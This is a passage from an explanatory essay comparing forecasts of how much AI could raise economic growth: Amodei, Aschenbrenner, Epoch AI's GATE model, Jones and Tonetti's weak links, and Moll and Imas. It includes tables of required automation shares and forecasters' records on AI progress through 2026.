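The list makes double-digit growth look less likely than it is. The five assumptions aren't independent, since AI good enough to automate the whole economy would probably be good at research as well. If each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would probably be higher than the 17% that independence implies. The fifth also isn't strictly necessary. Trammell and Korinek found that automating production alone could raise growth dramatically, and Erdil and Besiroglu got 30% growth from cheap AI workers without any new ideas.

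Moll and Imas have also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. This is a safer claim than the one in their article, because they would win even if growth reached 14%.

### The case for 10% or more

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that AI could raise growth to roughly 10% to 15% a year. He expects what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, meaning millions of AIs that are more capable than leading human experts and think much faster. Growth that fast would require them to raise output throughout the economy, including in physical jobs. But Moll and Imas report that in Anthropic's own economic model, growth stays in single digits in the "modest" and "substantial" scenarios and reaches double digits only in the "extreme" one.

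Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the decade ahead could bring growth of "30%/year and beyond". In his scenario, AI automates AI research, quickly becomes superintelligent and then solves robotics, and robots build more factories and more robots. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas take to mean growth of 100% a year.

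In Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model, investment in computing power leads to explosive growth. The share of tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute. Automation makes computing power more valuable, so companies buy more of it, which leads to more automation. This result depends on the assumption that enough effective compute can eventually automate every task. If some tasks need something other than more computing, such as a human worker because customers insist on one, those tasks limit growth, as weak links do in Jones and Tonetti's model.

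Growth in such models also depends on how much people save. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde gets growth of either 11.7% or 2.2% a year, depending on saving. In the earlier example of an economy where machines do all the work, growth was 6% a year when people saved 20% of output. It would be 2% if they saved 12%, and 11% if they saved 30%. Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee explosive growth, because the owners of the machines may prefer to spend the proceeds.

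In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu pointed out that double-digit growth had happened many times in countries that were catching up with richer ones, such as China. Those countries could copy what already worked elsewhere. The richest countries have not grown that fast, and to do so they would have to invent new methods, perhaps with AI's help.

Growth of 10% a year for ten years would make the economy about 2.6 times as large. The table, calculated from the formulas for weak links, gives the share of today's work that machines would have to take over within the decade to produce that growth, assuming that they can then do unlimited amounts of that work and that nothing else contributes to growth.

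| Elasticity of substitution | Labour and equipment move freely to the remaining tasks | Nothing moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 98% |

With an elasticity of one-half and full mobility, Amodei's lower figure requires machines to take over more than a third of all work within ten years, which is far short of full automation. It also requires nearly everyone they replace to become productive elsewhere. The bottom right-hand cell is close to the world Jones describes, in which almost every weak link has to be automated before growth can speed up much.

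Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes a similar objection to Jones and Tonetti. In their fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier than they allow. He is right that the past may be a poor guide to how fast automation will come because, as Besiroglu told Clancy, earlier machines each did one narrow job. But Bayesian Investor's forecast also requires robots, factories and power stations on a vast scale within 14 years, which faster software doesn't guarantee.

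### Forecasters underestimated AI, but not its effect on GDP

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though their forecasts held up well if "six months" was read as six to eighteen months.

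Some of the errors were large:

- Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% in September.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annual revenue of $90 billion between them by the end of 2026. They passed $100 billion by July.
- The authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.
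- In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median forecast for AI solving a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them in September 2026.

Forecasts for 2025 alone look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the actual score was 72.6%. The largest error was 20 percentage points, on a cybersecurity test. After this fairly accurate year, forecasts fell far behind actual progress in 2026, at least in mathematics.

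This record is a good reason to take short timelines for AI's abilities more seriously, but it doesn't show that growth will be explosive. Revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3% of American GDP, so the two companies could beat every revenue forecast without visibly changing GDP. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

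The lack of an effect also does not favour Jones or Moll and Imas over most of their opponents, who expected ordinary growth in 2026 too. Elon Musk is an exception, since Imas reports that Musk predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months. Moll and Imas suspect that people in AI companies see rapid change around them and wrongly assume that the rest of the economy will change just as fast.

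Todd's findings are more relevant to forecasts that assumed AI would be useful for only a few tasks. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise TFP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got 0.7 points a year. Both estimates predate AI that can complete a full day's programming task, and Acemoglu's now looks far too low unless companies are extremely slow to use what AI can do.

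### The forecasts compared

| Author | Date | Horizon | Growth per year | Decisive assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Next ten years | Less than 0.1 points added to TFP growth | AI improves only a small share of tasks, and only modestly |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | Next ten years | 0.7 points added to TFP growth | Acemoglu's approach with more favourable inputs |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | The decade ahead | 30% or more | AI automates AI research, then other research and physical work |
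| Amodei | February 2026 | Not specified | 10% to 15% | AI that outperforms leading experts spreads through the economy |
| Jones and Tonetti | March 2026 | 2075 | 2.5% | Automation continues at its historical pace |
| Jones and Tonetti | March 2026 | About 2060 | Rises without limit | The whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has |
| Jones | Summer 2026 | Several decades | Possibly above 5% | AI eventually removes nearly all weak links |
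| Bayesian Investor | July 2026 | 2040 | At least 30% | Automation comes much earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow |
| Douglas, as Moll and Imas read him | 2026 | The 2030s | 100% | AI and robots can expand the whole economy within a year |
| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | Next 10 to 15 years | 4% to 5% | AI's abilities grow explosively, but the economy adopts them slowly |
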